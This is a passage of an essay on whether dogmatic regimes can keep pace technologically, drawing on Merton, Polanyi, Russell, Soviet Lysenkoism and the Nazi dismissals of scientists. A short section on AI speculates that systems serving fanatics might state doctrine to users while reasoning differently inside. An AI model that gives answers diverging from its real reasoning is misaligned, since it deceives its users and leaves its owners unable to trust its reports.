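# Whether dogmatic and fanatical regimes can stay at the technological frontier

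## How ideology could hold back or help a state's technology

Historians and sociologists of science have long asked whether a government that treats a doctrine as beyond question, and punishes people who contradict it, can still do science and engineering as well as anyone in the world. More recently, the question has also come to bear on who could build and control advanced artificial intelligence. The Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin is the standard example for both answers. In August 1948 his government banned genetics in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who held that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. In August 1949 it exploded an atomic bomb. In *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed Lysenko's errors alongside Soviet nuclear research, and thought it very doubtful that the physics could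 long flourish in the atmosphere Stalin had produced. Soviet weapons physics did flourish, so a theory of how dogma affects technology has to explain that success as well as the ban on genetics.

### Dogma, fanaticism and autocracy

A dogmatic regime treats some doctrine as beyond question and punishes those who contradict it. A fanatical regime is a dogmatic regime that combines three traits: it is certain that some authority (a scripture, a leader, a party) cannot be wrong; it is totally loyal to its own side, which it sees as good, and hates the other, which it sees as evil; and it believes its cause justifies any means, including any violence. A regime can have a lot of one trait and little of another.

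Certainty, hatred of outsiders and violence affect technology in different ways. A regime that is certain of its doctrine decides in advance which evidence counts. One that hates outsiders removes people, including good physicists. One that uses violence makes engineers afraid, which changes what they are willing to tell ministers.

Autocracy is a way of ruling a country, and an autocrat may have no doctrine to defend. The American sociologist Robert Merton noted in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) that Louis XIV lent his authority to the founding of the French Academy of Sciences and that Peter the Great founded the academy in St Petersburg. Neither man tolerated much opposition. Yet Louis also persecuted the Huguenots, France's Protestants, and Russell counted the result among history's clearest examples of a country impoverishing itself through intolerance. France was an absolute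 monarchy throughout, but its treatment of religious minorities changed, and that treatment is the variable at issue here.

Some members of dogmatic and fanatical regimes are true believers, while others are careerists or are frightened. This difference may not matter much to a laboratory, since a rule against citing a theory binds the physicist whether or not the official enforcing it believes in the ideology.

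### Three ways to be at the frontier

The technological frontier is the best that anyone in the world can do in a field at a given time. A state can get there first by doing what nobody has done, or catch up by reproducing what others have already shown to be possible. Keeping pace means staying near the best across many fields for decades, including fields that nobody in government thought important at first.

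The Soviet Union was catching up when it tested its atomic bomb in 1949. The United States had exploded its first bomb four years earlier, which settled the largest uncertainty, whether such a weapon would work. Soviet biology after 1948 failed to keep pace with research elsewhere. The two halves of the Stalin puzzle therefore partly answer different questions, whether a regime can catch up and whether it can keep pace, and some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear which question each writer is addressing. Some remains, because Stalin treated the two sciences very differently, and anyone who wants to predict the next case needs to know why.

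Catching up with existing technology and keeping pace with new technology matter for different questions. A regime that can only catch up may still be able to build nuclear weapons, so its neighbours have reason to fear it. An economist predicting whether it will be rich in fifty years also needs to know whether it can keep pace.

### Four harms and four offsets

Ideology can damage a state's technology by several mechanisms, which often occur together but need not:

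- The regime bans true theories, and its engineers and farmers have to work from false ones. Soviet plant breeders after 1948 had to do without the gene.
- Able people leave or lose their posts, whatever they think about the science. Germany began dismissing Jewish scientists in 1933, and some of the exiles later worked on the American bomb.
- Truth becomes dangerous to tell, so subordinates send false reports upward and the leadership plans on them. In China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials reported grain that no field had grown.
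- Leaders choose goals for doctrine's sake. The Islamic State spent fighters on Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there.

Against these stand four ways of escaping or offsetting the cost:

- Compartmentalisation keeps doctrine out of the fields on which the regime's power depends while enforcing it elsewhere. Stalin's bomb physicists went on using relativity and quantum mechanics while geneticists lost their laboratories.
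- Theft lets a closed society live off the discoveries of open ones. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb.
- Mobilisation concentrates money, labour and talent on one goal by command. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its output on its military and nuclear programme, although many of its people are malnourished.
- The devotion of members can replace equipment or pay. Japan's kamikaze pilots did the work of a guidance system that Japan had not managed to field.

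The offsets do not help equally with every test. Theft helps a state catch up but is nearly useless for getting there first, because the machine has to exist before anyone can steal it. Mobilisation can serve either purpose, but it pulls engineers into one programme from other work, so a regime that relies on it should do worse at keeping pace. Compartmentalisation requires the leadership to know which sciences will matter. That was easy for nuclear physics after Hiroshima but would have been much harder in 1930, when the nucleus was an academic topic.

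Most of these mechanisms are not unique to dogmatic regimes. A dictator with no ideology can punish people for reporting bad news, and democracies steal secrets and mobilise for war. The United States built its atomic bomb through a secret project under military command. Only the banning of theories is nearly unique to dogmatic regimes, and even there, free science does something superficially similar.

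### Merton, Polanyi and Russell

Most of the argument comes from three mid-twentieth-century writers. One of them, Merton, wrote in wartime, when what he called local contagions of anti-intellectualism threatened to become epidemic. He held that science rests on four norms, which scientists experience as moral obligations and not merely as efficient procedure. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by observation and established knowledge, never by the race, nationality, religion or class of the person making it. "Communism", which here has nothing to do with Marx, makes findings common property and secrecy a breach of duty. Hillmert (2021) stresses in *Normative Structure of Social Science* that disinterestedness is a feature of the institution, not a virtue of individual scientists. Organised scepticism asks scientists to suspend judgement and examine any belief by logic and evidence,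 including beliefs that other institutions have made into ritual. A dogmatic regime is such an institution, so it is likely to come into conflict with scientists even when they have no political intentions.

Universalism matters most for technology, because a state that violates it still needs the results. Merton wrote, "The Haber process cannot be invalidated by a Nuremberg decree." German explosives depended on this process, which makes ammonia from the air and was invented by a chemist of Jewish descent. Merton added that universalism applies to who may work in science as well as to which claims are accepted, and that excluding people for any reason except incompetence means less knowledge. He noticed that defenders of a racial science rarely attack universalism openly. Instead, they argue that the excluded scientists' work is bad science, which concedes that work should be judged by its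 scientific quality.

He treated the idea that science develops best in a democratic order as a provisional assumption, said that the comparative studies were few and scattered, and denied that science is confined to democracies. He wanted to know the ratio of scientific achievement to scientific potential. His own examples also show that scientists outside dogmatic regimes sometimes judged science by nationality. During the First World War, French and English scientists disparaged the enemy's science on national grounds, as German scientists did, although France and Britain were not dictatorships.

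In 1948 a Soviet philosophy journal insisted that science is "national in form and class in content". Merton replied in a later footnote that this confuses two claims. A society may well influence which problems its scientists find interesting, but it cannot set the criteria by which an answer is correct. A regime that orders its chemists to work on rocket fuel has only chosen the problem, so they may still produce very good fuel.

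In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued against central direction of science, even in the choice of problems. He thought it would bring progress "virtually to a standstill". He was answering British scientists who wanted research planned for public welfare and were encouraged by reports of Soviet success. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that many helpers must finish quickly. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone would fail, since few of one person's pieces would fit together, and giving everyone a full duplicate set would be hardly better. The helpers should instead work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each new piece shows someone else the next move. If one person directed every move, the group would be only as good as that person.

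The claim, stated that strongly, is hard to reconcile with the bomb projects on either side. The jigsaw argument applies only when the end result is unknown, so that nobody can plan the steps beforehand. Once a rival has exploded a bomb, the result is known, at least in outline, and a director can assign the work. By Polanyi's reasoning, then, central planning should hinder a state much more when it is trying to be first than when it is catching up. A government can also adopt central planning without any dogma, so a study that finds Soviet science lagging cannot by itself show whether planning or dogma was to blame.

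Michael Polanyi admitted that free science has an orthodoxy and enforces it. Journals reject papers that seem implausible, and he remarked that laboratories would severely discourage a new test of whether organisms inherit acquired characteristics, which was Lysenko's doctrine. He conceded that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work for a time. But in free science, scientists hold authority over one another, with nobody above them, and they give their highest esteem to originality. The training that teaches novices the accepted view therefore also equips them to overturn it, an opportunity that Lysenko's opponents lacked. If Polanyi is right, a dogmatic regime mainly loses the ability to correct mistakes, and the loss should grow the longer a false doctrine stands.

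In his essay "Why Fanaticism Brings Defeat", Bertrand Russell argued that victory in modern war depends on resources, industrial and scientific skill, and shrewd leadership. He thought fanatics fall behind people with a more cosmopolitan outlook because they will not accept discoveries made by their enemies. As evidence, he said that sceptical generals built the Roman empire and superstitious successors lost it, that Spain declined after expelling its Jews and Moors, and that Hitler failed to get an atomic bomb largely because he would not employ physicists who were Jews or opponents of the Nazis. The essay appeared in *The Listener*, a BBC magazine, on 23 September 1948, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 61499* (2004). McMaster University's *Volume 25 Quotations* gives extracts.

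Russell's historical evidence is weaker than the proposed mechanism. He chose the cases himself, and in several of them the causation could run the other way, since a losing empire may turn to fanaticism because it is losing. The case closest to him in time, the Soviet Union in the Second World War, is awkward for his argument. He classed the Russians among those "goaded into self-defence by unprovoked attacks", which is fair as to motive, but Stalin's state was dogmatic by any reasonable definition, and it played a large part in defeating Hitler.

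In "Culture and the State", another 1948 piece in the McMaster University selection, Russell wrote that Soviet tyranny must crush important achievement "even in the purely technical sphere" and leave the country further and further behind. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb the next year, which cast doubt on his forecast. By 1954 Russell claimed only that scientific warfare is unlikely to stay successful for long without intellectual freedom, and he allowed that bigotry might next hamper atomic research in the United States. This later claim, about keeping pace, is much more defensible, but "long" is so vague that four decades of Soviet superpower status neither confirm nor refute it.

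### The epistemic penalty and AI

Writers concerned with the long-run risks of AI have revived Russell's argument. They use the term "epistemic penalty" for the scientific, technical or strategic ability a regime loses by refusing evidence against its doctrine. They argue that the penalty compounds, so a fanatical regime's prospects worsen the longer it takes to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. The penalty would matter little, they add, if fanatics built such AI first. Their examples of the penalty include the Great Leap Forward, Germany's uranium project and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. As with many such cases, it is hard to tell whether doctrine was responsible for Pearl Harbor, because Japan was under an American oil embargo in 1941 and may have gambled out of desperation.

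They concede that compartmentalisation and theft are two ways a regime can keep its ideology from holding back its technology. Theft matters more with AI, because anyone who has a trained model's weights, a file of numbers, can run the model. The Soviet Union, by contrast, still had to do years of engineering after it stole a bomb design.

AI might raise or lower the technological penalty for dogmatism, though both conjectures are speculative so far. In the first, a regime that insists on AI systems conforming to its worldview loses to rivals whose systems are built to find out what is true. In the second, AI systems that serve fanatics learn to compartmentalise as the fanatics do, stating the doctrine to users while reasoning from evidence internally.

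The first conjecture holds only if the damage spreads. Forbidding a model to discuss one massacre would have to make it worse at chemistry or writing software, or else the regime would have to censor subjects that its engineers need. The second conjecture avoids that damage but creates another problem. A system that has learned to give answers that differ from its reasoning is a poor source of honest reports. Its owners may be unable to tell whether it gives them the answers they want only about the doctrine or also about a reactor. The old problem of officials sending false reports to their superiors would then recur with the model.

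### A comparison in which only dogma differs

Nearly all the historical evidence makes it hard to isolate the effect of ideology, because dogmatic regimes also tend to be autocratic, and many have been poor, centrally planned, at war or under sanctions. Each of those conditions can hold back technology on its own. Even the comparison between North and South Korea, sometimes treated as a natural experiment, does not isolate ideology. One people split into two states in the middle of the twentieth century, and the South is now more than twenty times richer per head, but the two states also differ in their economic systems, allies and access to trade.

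Better comparisons hold more things fixed. Comparing two sciences under one government, such as Soviet genetics and Soviet physics, holds the dictator, the economy and the war fixed, though the sciences still differ in military value and in how much spies could supply. Comparing one science in one country before and after the regime adopts a doctrine about it avoids those differences, but other changes in the same years could also affect the result. If the field recovers after the regime drops the doctrine but keeps autocracy and planning, dogma probably caused some of the harm. Comparing dogmatic autocracies with undogmatic ones of similar wealth would isolate the effect of doctrine best, but there is no agreed way to measure doctrine. All of these comparisons need Merton's ratio rather than a raw count of inventions, because Germany in 1933 had far more science to lose than most countries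 ever had.

Because doctrine may control some fields and not others, it is easy to make the theory that dogma holds back technology impossible to disprove. If researchers blame doctrine for every failure of a dogmatic regime, and explain every success by saying that doctrine had not reached that field, no case could be evidence against the theory. The test is fair only if they can establish how far doctrine reached into a field, from decrees, dismissals and censored textbooks, before looking at how well the field did.

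## Soviet genetics under Lysenko

At the start of the 1930s Soviet genetics was among the best in the world, and the Communist Party had paid for much of it. *A "Second Front" in Soviet Genetics* (Krementsov, 1996) attributes the field's rapid growth in the 1920s largely to geneticists' authority with government agencies. The state founded research institutes across the country and put genetics into the curriculum of every biological, agricultural and medical school. Nikolai Vavilov, the field's leading figure, travelled to about fifty countries to collect seeds for breeding and ran a national network of breeding stations. In Moscow, Nikolai Koltsov headed an institute where Sergei Chetverikov studied how genes vary in wild populations. Yuri Filipchenko's pupil Theodosius Dobzhansky left Leningrad for the United States and became one of the century's main evolutionary biologists. Hermann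 Muller, the American who discovered that X-rays cause mutations, worked in Vavilov's institute for about four years from 1933, and Moscow was due to host the world congress of genetics in 1937.

The government that supported this research was already a one-party Marxist state that jailed its opponents, so neither Marxism nor autocracy was enough by itself to prevent good genetics. The decline of Soviet genetics between 1930 and 1948 needs a more specific explanation.

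### What Lysenko claimed

Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, began studying how cold affects crops while working at a breeding station in Azerbaijan. Winter wheat flowers only after weeks of cold, so farmers sow it in autumn, and a hard winter can kill it. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seed, a treatment he called vernalisation, and then sowing it in spring. The effect is real, and American, Russian and German researchers had described it decades earlier, but they had not found that it raised yields.

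Lysenko also claimed that the change was heritable, so that a breeder could "retrain" a winter wheat into a spring one. This was false, because chilling changes how the treated plant develops but not the genes in its pollen and egg cells, so the seed it produces needs chilling again. He later denied that genes existed, and claimed to have turned durum wheat into common wheat by sowing it in autumn for a few years, although durum has 28 chromosomes and common wheat has 42. Biologists have since found some heritable changes that don't alter the DNA sequence, but these are minor and unstable, and they act on the genes whose existence Lysenko denied.

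Lysenko could not have found his errors with his methods, because he rejected statistics. Eric Ashby, a botanist attached to the Australian legation in Moscow in 1944 and 1945, visited Lysenko's laboratory several times. Krementsov reports that Ashby concluded the experiments had so far proved nothing against the geneticists.

### Promises and accusations

Forced collectivisation had thrown Soviet farming into crisis by 1930, and the government wanted quick remedies. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how this favoured Lysenko, who offered new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists offered them in four or five. In 1929 several senior breeders and plant physiologists called vernalisation promising but advised thorough tests before farms adopted it. In 1931 the authorities ordered farms to adopt it anyway. After the famine of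 1932–33 the commissar for agriculture told Vavilov to give Lysenko every assistance, and Vavilov did so in good faith.

Lysenko's political language came largely from Isaak Prezent, the head of a society of Marxist biologists, who joined him in 1932. They named their doctrine "Michurinist biology" after Ivan Michurin, a popular Russian fruit breeder who died in 1935 and whose main ideas had little to do with theirs. They called genetics "Mendelism-Weismannism-Morganism", after an Austrian monk, a German and an American, which made it sound foreign. Lysenko was calling genetics hostile to supporters of communism by 1934, according to *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001).

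Political language became more useful to Lysenko as his agronomy failed. By 1935 it was clear that vernalisation took far too much labour and could lower the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, which suited Stalin, who was about to begin the Great Purge. During 1936–38 the state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences on false charges, including its president. Lysenko became president in 1938. In June 1939 he and Prezent complained to the prime minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements. Borinskaya and colleagues say this complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. Vavilov starved to death in prison early in 1943.

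The purge also killed generals, engineers and loyal party officials who had no part in the dispute over heredity, so a geneticist's death can't automatically be attributed to Lysenko's theory. The link to Lysenko is clearer at Vavilov's plant institute. After Vavilov's arrest, a former student who had sided with Lysenko took charge and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten leading researchers there were shot or died in prison, and twelve more survived long terms in prison or exile.

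### How close the geneticists came

By 1941 Lysenko's followers held almost all the genetics research institutes, though geneticists kept their university posts and a few laboratories. The war then improved the geneticists' position. Stalin wanted American and British help, so he encouraged scientific contacts, which Krementsov shows Soviet geneticists used skilfully. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist sent to the founding conference of the United Nations in San Francisco in 1945, spent his spare time there asking American colleagues for support. Dobzhansky translated Lysenko's own book into English because he thought letting people read it was the best way to discredit Lysenko. Reviewers in the major biological journals kept their criticism scientific so that Moscow would have no political excuse to ignore it.

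In April 1948 Lysenko's critics seemed to have won over part of the party. Yuri Zhdanov, a chemist who headed the Central Committee's science section and whose father was one of Stalin's closest associates, attacked Lysenko in a lecture to party officials for trying to suppress other approaches. According to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, Lysenko then wrote to Stalin, complaining of persecution and offering to resign as president of the agricultural academy, and Zhdanov had to apologise.

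Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, and his correspondence with Stalin supports them, though historians have often described the dispute as a near victory for genetics. The geneticists had persuaded many officials, but there is little sign that they ever persuaded Stalin. In October 1947 Lysenko asked him for administrative measures against the geneticists, and within four days Stalin replied that Michurin's was the only scientific theory in biology and promised the party's support. Beresten and Sukhomlyn (2026) also say the party began dismantling genetics centres in 1947. Stalin had a practical reason to back Lysenko as well. About two million people had died in another famine after the war, and Lysenko was promising a branching wheat, bred from seeds Stalin had given him, that would yield 15,000 kilograms a hectare when ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 700 or 800.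 The Cold War had also made the geneticists' Western friends a liability.

### The August session and the ban

According to Medvedev (2003), in *Stalin och Lysenko*, Lysenko and the senior party official Georgy Malenkov visited Stalin in the Kremlin on 27 July 1948 because Lysenko wanted his approval for a report on the state of biology. Four days later Lysenko read the report to about 700 scientists, agronomists and farm specialists at a session of his academy. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or the freedom to discuss it. One pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. Joseph Rapoport, who had found ways of causing mutations with chemicals, predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes were made of.

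Many at the meeting still thought they were taking part in a scientific argument. Then, in the closing remarks printed as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had examined his report and approved it. The audience rose and applauded. Three of the eight who had opposed him recanted on the spot, and four did so later. The eighth, Rapoport, refused, and the party expelled him.

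On 23 August 1948 the minister of higher education told universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought Michurinist doctrine. Three days later the USSR Academy of Sciences, the country's main research body, issued a decree, *Michurinist Biology* (1948), that removed the head of its biology division and the director of its institute of evolutionary morphology and abolished its cytogenetics laboratory. In a companion resolution, *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the Academy's governing board confessed to having supported "formal-genetic pseudo-science" and ordered biologists to fight servility to foreign science. Officials had textbooks pulped and stocks of mutant organisms destroyed.

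### Counting the damage

Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed the Academy's commission on the history of Soviet genetics, wrote that "several thousands" of people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership posts after the session. He counted 127 teachers dismissed outright in the autumn of 1948, including 66 professors. Popular accounts, which usually cite Vadim Birstein's book *The Perversion of Knowledge*, say that more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or went to prison. The size of that figure is plausible, but the description is probably too strong, because Strunnikov's "several thousands" includes people who were only demoted or removed from leadership posts, and his description does not mention prison.

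Local figures are patchy. In the Siberian town of Tomsk, more than 50 people lost their posts. Borinskaya and colleagues report that dozens of leading biologists were affected at Moscow State University, whereas *Memorial Plaque to the Victims of Lysenkoism at the Biological Faculty of Moscow State University* (2023) describes a plaque with 22 names. The counts may use different criteria, and nobody seems to have reconciled them. Most of the executions and prison deaths seem to have come between 1936 and 1943, and the mass dismissals in 1948. A single total for "Lysenko's victims" therefore combines people killed in the general terror with people dismissed under the ban on genetics.

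Losses also depended on who carried out the orders. The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and president of the Academy of Sciences, endorsed Lysenko in public and in return was allowed to purge the Academy's institutes himself. They lost fewer staff than the universities did. In his diary, he wrote that everything was "so sad and shameful". *President of Stalin's Academy* (Kojevnikov 1996) reports that he sometimes worked quietly against decisions he promoted officially.

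The Soviet Union banned the teaching of genetics in schools and universities in 1948, and the subject returned to the general curriculum only after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Leningrad was an early exception, with lectures from 1955 and a new textbook in 1963. A biologist who entered university at eighteen in 1948 could therefore have reached the age of thirty-four without taking a course in genetics.

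How much the ban on genetics harmed Soviet farming is uncertain, and nobody has produced a credible estimate in tonnes of grain. This is partly because some breeders used genetics but publicly credited Michurinist biology. Pavel Lukyanenko, a student of Vavilov's, did so at the August session, after using genetic methods to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat. Other leading breeders did much the same, so the country kept some of the benefit of genetics. But they were working from older knowledge and could not legally train successors in it.

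The largest identifiable loss to medicine came before the ban, when the state executed Solomon Levit, a founder of Soviet medical genetics, in the purge. The August session later encouraged imitators, and in 1950 the academies held meetings to celebrate two of them. Olga Lepeshinskaya claimed to have seen cells form out of unstructured living matter. Gevork Boshyan claimed that viruses turned into bacteria and back again, which would have left any doctor who believed him with no stable idea of what caused an infection.

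Molecular biology probably suffered most. Researchers elsewhere worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, five years into the ban, when Soviet biologists were officially working with ideas half a century old and had little contact with foreign colleagues. Borinskaya and colleagues think the effects still persist, because several generations trained under Michurinists. Their paper does not try to separate the effect of the ban from other causes of a Soviet lag, such as the war, the purge and the general isolation of Soviet science. The ban must still account for a good part of the lag, since the country had the people to work in the new field and dismissed them just as it was starting.

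### Whether Lysenko caused the famines

The dates of the Soviet famines do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that Lysenko caused millions of deaths there. Around six million people died in 1932–33, after the state had collectivised the farms and seized their grain. Lysenko was then a promising agronomist with one fashionable technique, vernalisation, and Vavilov still ran the agricultural academy. The postwar famine came in 1946–47, before the ban on genetics. Both famines helped Lysenko, because they made officials desperate for someone who promised more food. Vernalisation may have lowered some harvests, but there is no evidence that it lowered them nearly as much as collectivisation did. China's famine after 1958 needs separate treatment, because planners there did borrow some of his ideas.

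Lysenko therefore bears little of the blame, but dogma still bears some. Collectivisation was a doctrinal policy, and the government kept to it while people starved. The policy also had other purposes, mainly extracting grain to pay for industry, so doctrine was not solely to blame. The Lysenko affair is good evidence of how a ban affects a science, but not of how it affects a country's food supply.

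### Doctrine or patronage

A more serious objection is that Marxism may have had little to do with Lysenkoism. Lysenko started with a technique, and Prezent supplied a philosophy later. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Nils Roll-Hansen's history of the affair, calls Lysenko an opportunist but stresses how promising vernalisation looked at first. He took over an institute or an academy at each step of his rise. Muller opposed him from the mid-1930s yet remained a committed communist. East Germany, a Marxist dictatorship under Soviet control, hardly adopted his biology. Stalin edited the 1948 report himself and was sceptical of Lysenko's claim that all science has a class character. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent, the movement's ideologist, but left Lysenko in place.

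Marxism does not seem to have settled which view of heredity was correct. A clever philosopher could have defended the gene as a material object, which it is, and several geneticists had tried. But Stalin had his own reasons for believing in the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which suited his hopes of transforming nature and people. The philosopher Zinovy Beletsky told the August session, in *The struggle for a dialectical-materialist direction in biology* (1948), that Lysenko's was the correct Marxist view of heredity.

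Patronage explains Lysenko's victory better than it explains what happened to his opponents. When ministers in other countries have backed cranks, the crank has usually received money, while other scientists have complained, kept their laboratories and waited for him to fail. Soviet geneticists lost that option in August 1948, because the party had a procedure for turning a disputed claim into doctrine that nobody could question, and officials in every university who knew how to enforce it. Kojevnikov traces the August session to the party's rituals of internal discussion, which scientists had adopted to settle their own disputes, with confusing results. On this reading, the damage came from the regime's habit of establishing official truths, though its choice of which to adopt in biology depended on ambition, hunger and Stalin's taste.

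If that is right, a regime's doctrinal texts are a poor guide to which sciences it will ruin. Better predictors are whether the regime can make a scientific claim compulsory and whether anyone in a threatened field has reason to ask it to.

### Shelter among physicists and chemists

Stalin let a botanical journal print criticism of Lysenko in 1952, but he died the next year, and Lysenko won over Khrushchev with new promises about yields. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter, written by three biologists, urging the party leadership to end Lysenko's monopoly. The signatories included physicists the leadership could not easily ignore, among them Lev Landau, Igor Tamm, and Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich of the nuclear weapons programme. Physics had escaped a similar campaign because officials called off a planned conference against relativity and quantum theory to protect work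 on the bomb. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and it was still unsafe to criticise him.

Genetics therefore returned through institutes in other fields. Borinskaya and colleagues note that physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences began to set up genetics laboratories in 1956 and 1957. Nikolai Dubinin, whose cytogenetics laboratory the Academy had abolished in 1948, got a new one in its biophysics institute. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, took geneticists into his atomic energy institute, and the chemist Nikolai Semenov took Rapoport into his institute of chemical physics. These institutes could justify the work because a country with nuclear weapons needed to know how radiation affects heredity, and Lysenko did not control their budgets or directors. A new institute of cytology and genetics opened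 in Novosibirsk, far from Moscow, in the same period.

This saved people and skills more than it saved the discipline as a whole. A few laboratories could keep research going, but they could not train the country's doctors, teachers and plant breeders. After Khrushchev fell, the party stopped supporting Lysenko but kept its monopoly of power and the planned economy. Genetics then revived in research and teaching, so the doctrine had probably done harm separate from that of party rule and central planning. The revival was slow because the people whom the doctrine had promoted still had their jobs. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

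## The expulsion of scientists from Nazi Germany and the "Deutsche Physik" campaign

When the Soviet government banned genetics, it also dismissed geneticists, so it is hard to tell how much damage came from losing the theory and how much from losing the people. These effects are easier to separate in Nazi Germany. From 1933, its government drove out scientists because of their ancestry or politics, regardless of their views on physics. A group of German physicists also tried to get relativity and much of quantum theory rejected as Jewish, but they failed, and most physicists who kept their jobs continued to use both.

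### The civil service law of April 1933

The National Socialists took power at the end of January 1933, and on 7 April they passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service to remove Jews and political opponents from state employment. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal, so some baptised Christians also lost their posts. The law at first exempted Jews who had been in office since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The racial laws of 1935 ended these exemptions, and the government extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938.

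The 1933 civil service law was part of a purge of the whole civil service and was not aimed at science, according to Gordin, Grunden and colleagues (2003), in *"Ideologically Correct" Science*. The government apparently did little planning for the purge, which followed a failed national boycott of Jewish businesses. They treat the public campaign against Albert Einstein as an exception. Universities lost most of their Jewish scientists in 1933 because the party cared about who taught the young. The Prussian Academy of Sciences, which did not teach, kept its last Jewish member until 1938. The education ministry then wanted his removal kept quiet so that the public would not learn that the academy had still had a Jewish member.

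In a 2012 draft of *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger counted the scientists dismissed from German and Austrian universities between 1933 and 1940 and calculated how much of each field's earlier research they had produced.

| Field | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of papers in top journals before 1933 | Their share of citations to those papers |
|---|---|---|---|
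| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

The citation figures for physics and mathematics probably depend heavily on a few people, such as Einstein and the mathematician John von Neumann. They also include citations from later decades, so they reflect the work's later influence as well as its reputation in 1933. But the dismissed scientists had also published more papers, on average, than their colleagues. The dismissed mathematicians were younger too, with an average age of 43, compared with 50 for those who stayed.

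The losses were very uneven. In 1933 and 1934, Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost five of 13. These were the two leading centres of mathematics in Germany. Fifteen of the country's 33 mathematics departments lost nobody. Heidelberg eventually lost 60 per cent of its mathematicians but no physicists. In 1934 the education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert reportedly answered that there was really none any more.

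### What the dismissals did to students, colleagues and departments

Because some departments lost half their staff and others lost nobody, Waldinger could compare students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not, before and after 1933. *Quality Matters* (2010) covers all 690 people who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all departments in the same way, including most Nazi education policy. Waldinger measured the quality of a department by the citations to its professors' earlier papers.

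A fall of one standard deviation in faculty quality cut a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points, and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by about 10. These effects are large, since only 24 per cent of students published the dissertation in a top journal and only 19 per cent became full professors. Leaving out the Jewish students did not change the results, so persecution of the students themselves cannot explain the effects.

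In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who remained at German universities up to 1938. He found no evidence that they became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones.

Waldinger then compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings. Allied bombers destroyed many university laboratories, but they could not aim precisely enough to target a particular department, so which departments they hit within a city was largely a matter of chance. The published version of *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) estimates that, in the short run, losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its research output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. A typical department had about ten scientists, so a 10 per cent loss meant losing about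 one person.

The difference grew with time. The 2012 draft covers 105 departments at seven dates from 1926 to 1980. It found that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961 and may have been slightly ahead by 1970, perhaps because they had rebuilt with better facilities. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. By then nearly all the dismissed scientists would have retired anyway, and most of these universities had been in a democracy for three decades.

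The findings that departments suffered for almost fifty years and that the colleagues who stayed did not suffer at all are compatible, because the studies measure different things. An established professor already has research problems, a reputation and correspondents in other cities, and can manage without nearby colleagues, whereas a doctoral student depends on the local professors for nearly all of this. Another version of the peer-effects paper gives much the same explanation, and also reports that professors' output did depend on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. The published abstract does not repeat the co-author finding, so that finding deserves less weight.

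A department's total output can also fall even if none of its remaining scientists publishes less, because it loses the dismissed scientists' papers. The department then has to replace those scientists, and Waldinger found that the damage lasted mainly because the quality of hires fell permanently, especially where a department had lost its best scientists. Good scientists are better at recognising and attracting other good scientists, and a weak appointee gets to vote on the next appointment. The doctoral results suggest that hiring may also have suffered because the candidates for later posts included students who had lost their supervisors, but Waldinger's estimates do not test this.

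Gordin and colleagues are more positive about the replacements, stressing how quickly generally competent scientists acceptable to the regime filled the vacancies. In mathematics, at least, many chairs stayed empty for years because the dismissed professors were formally in early retirement and the states did not want to pay both a pension and a salary for the same post. The two accounts differ less about the quality of the replacements, since a competent successor could still be much weaker than a predecessor such as Max Born.

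The draft estimates that the dismissals led the affected departments to publish 9,576 fewer papers in top journals between 1933 and 1980, a loss of about a third of their output. It estimates that the bombing led to a loss of about 1,000. The first figure may overstate Germany's loss because it comes from comparing affected departments with unaffected ones. If a good physicist went to Munich instead of Göttingen, the gap between the two departments would widen even though Germany had kept the physicist. The method also misses any harm that affected all departments equally. The finding that people mattered more than buildings is much more reliable than the estimated number of missing papers.

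### Where the exiles went

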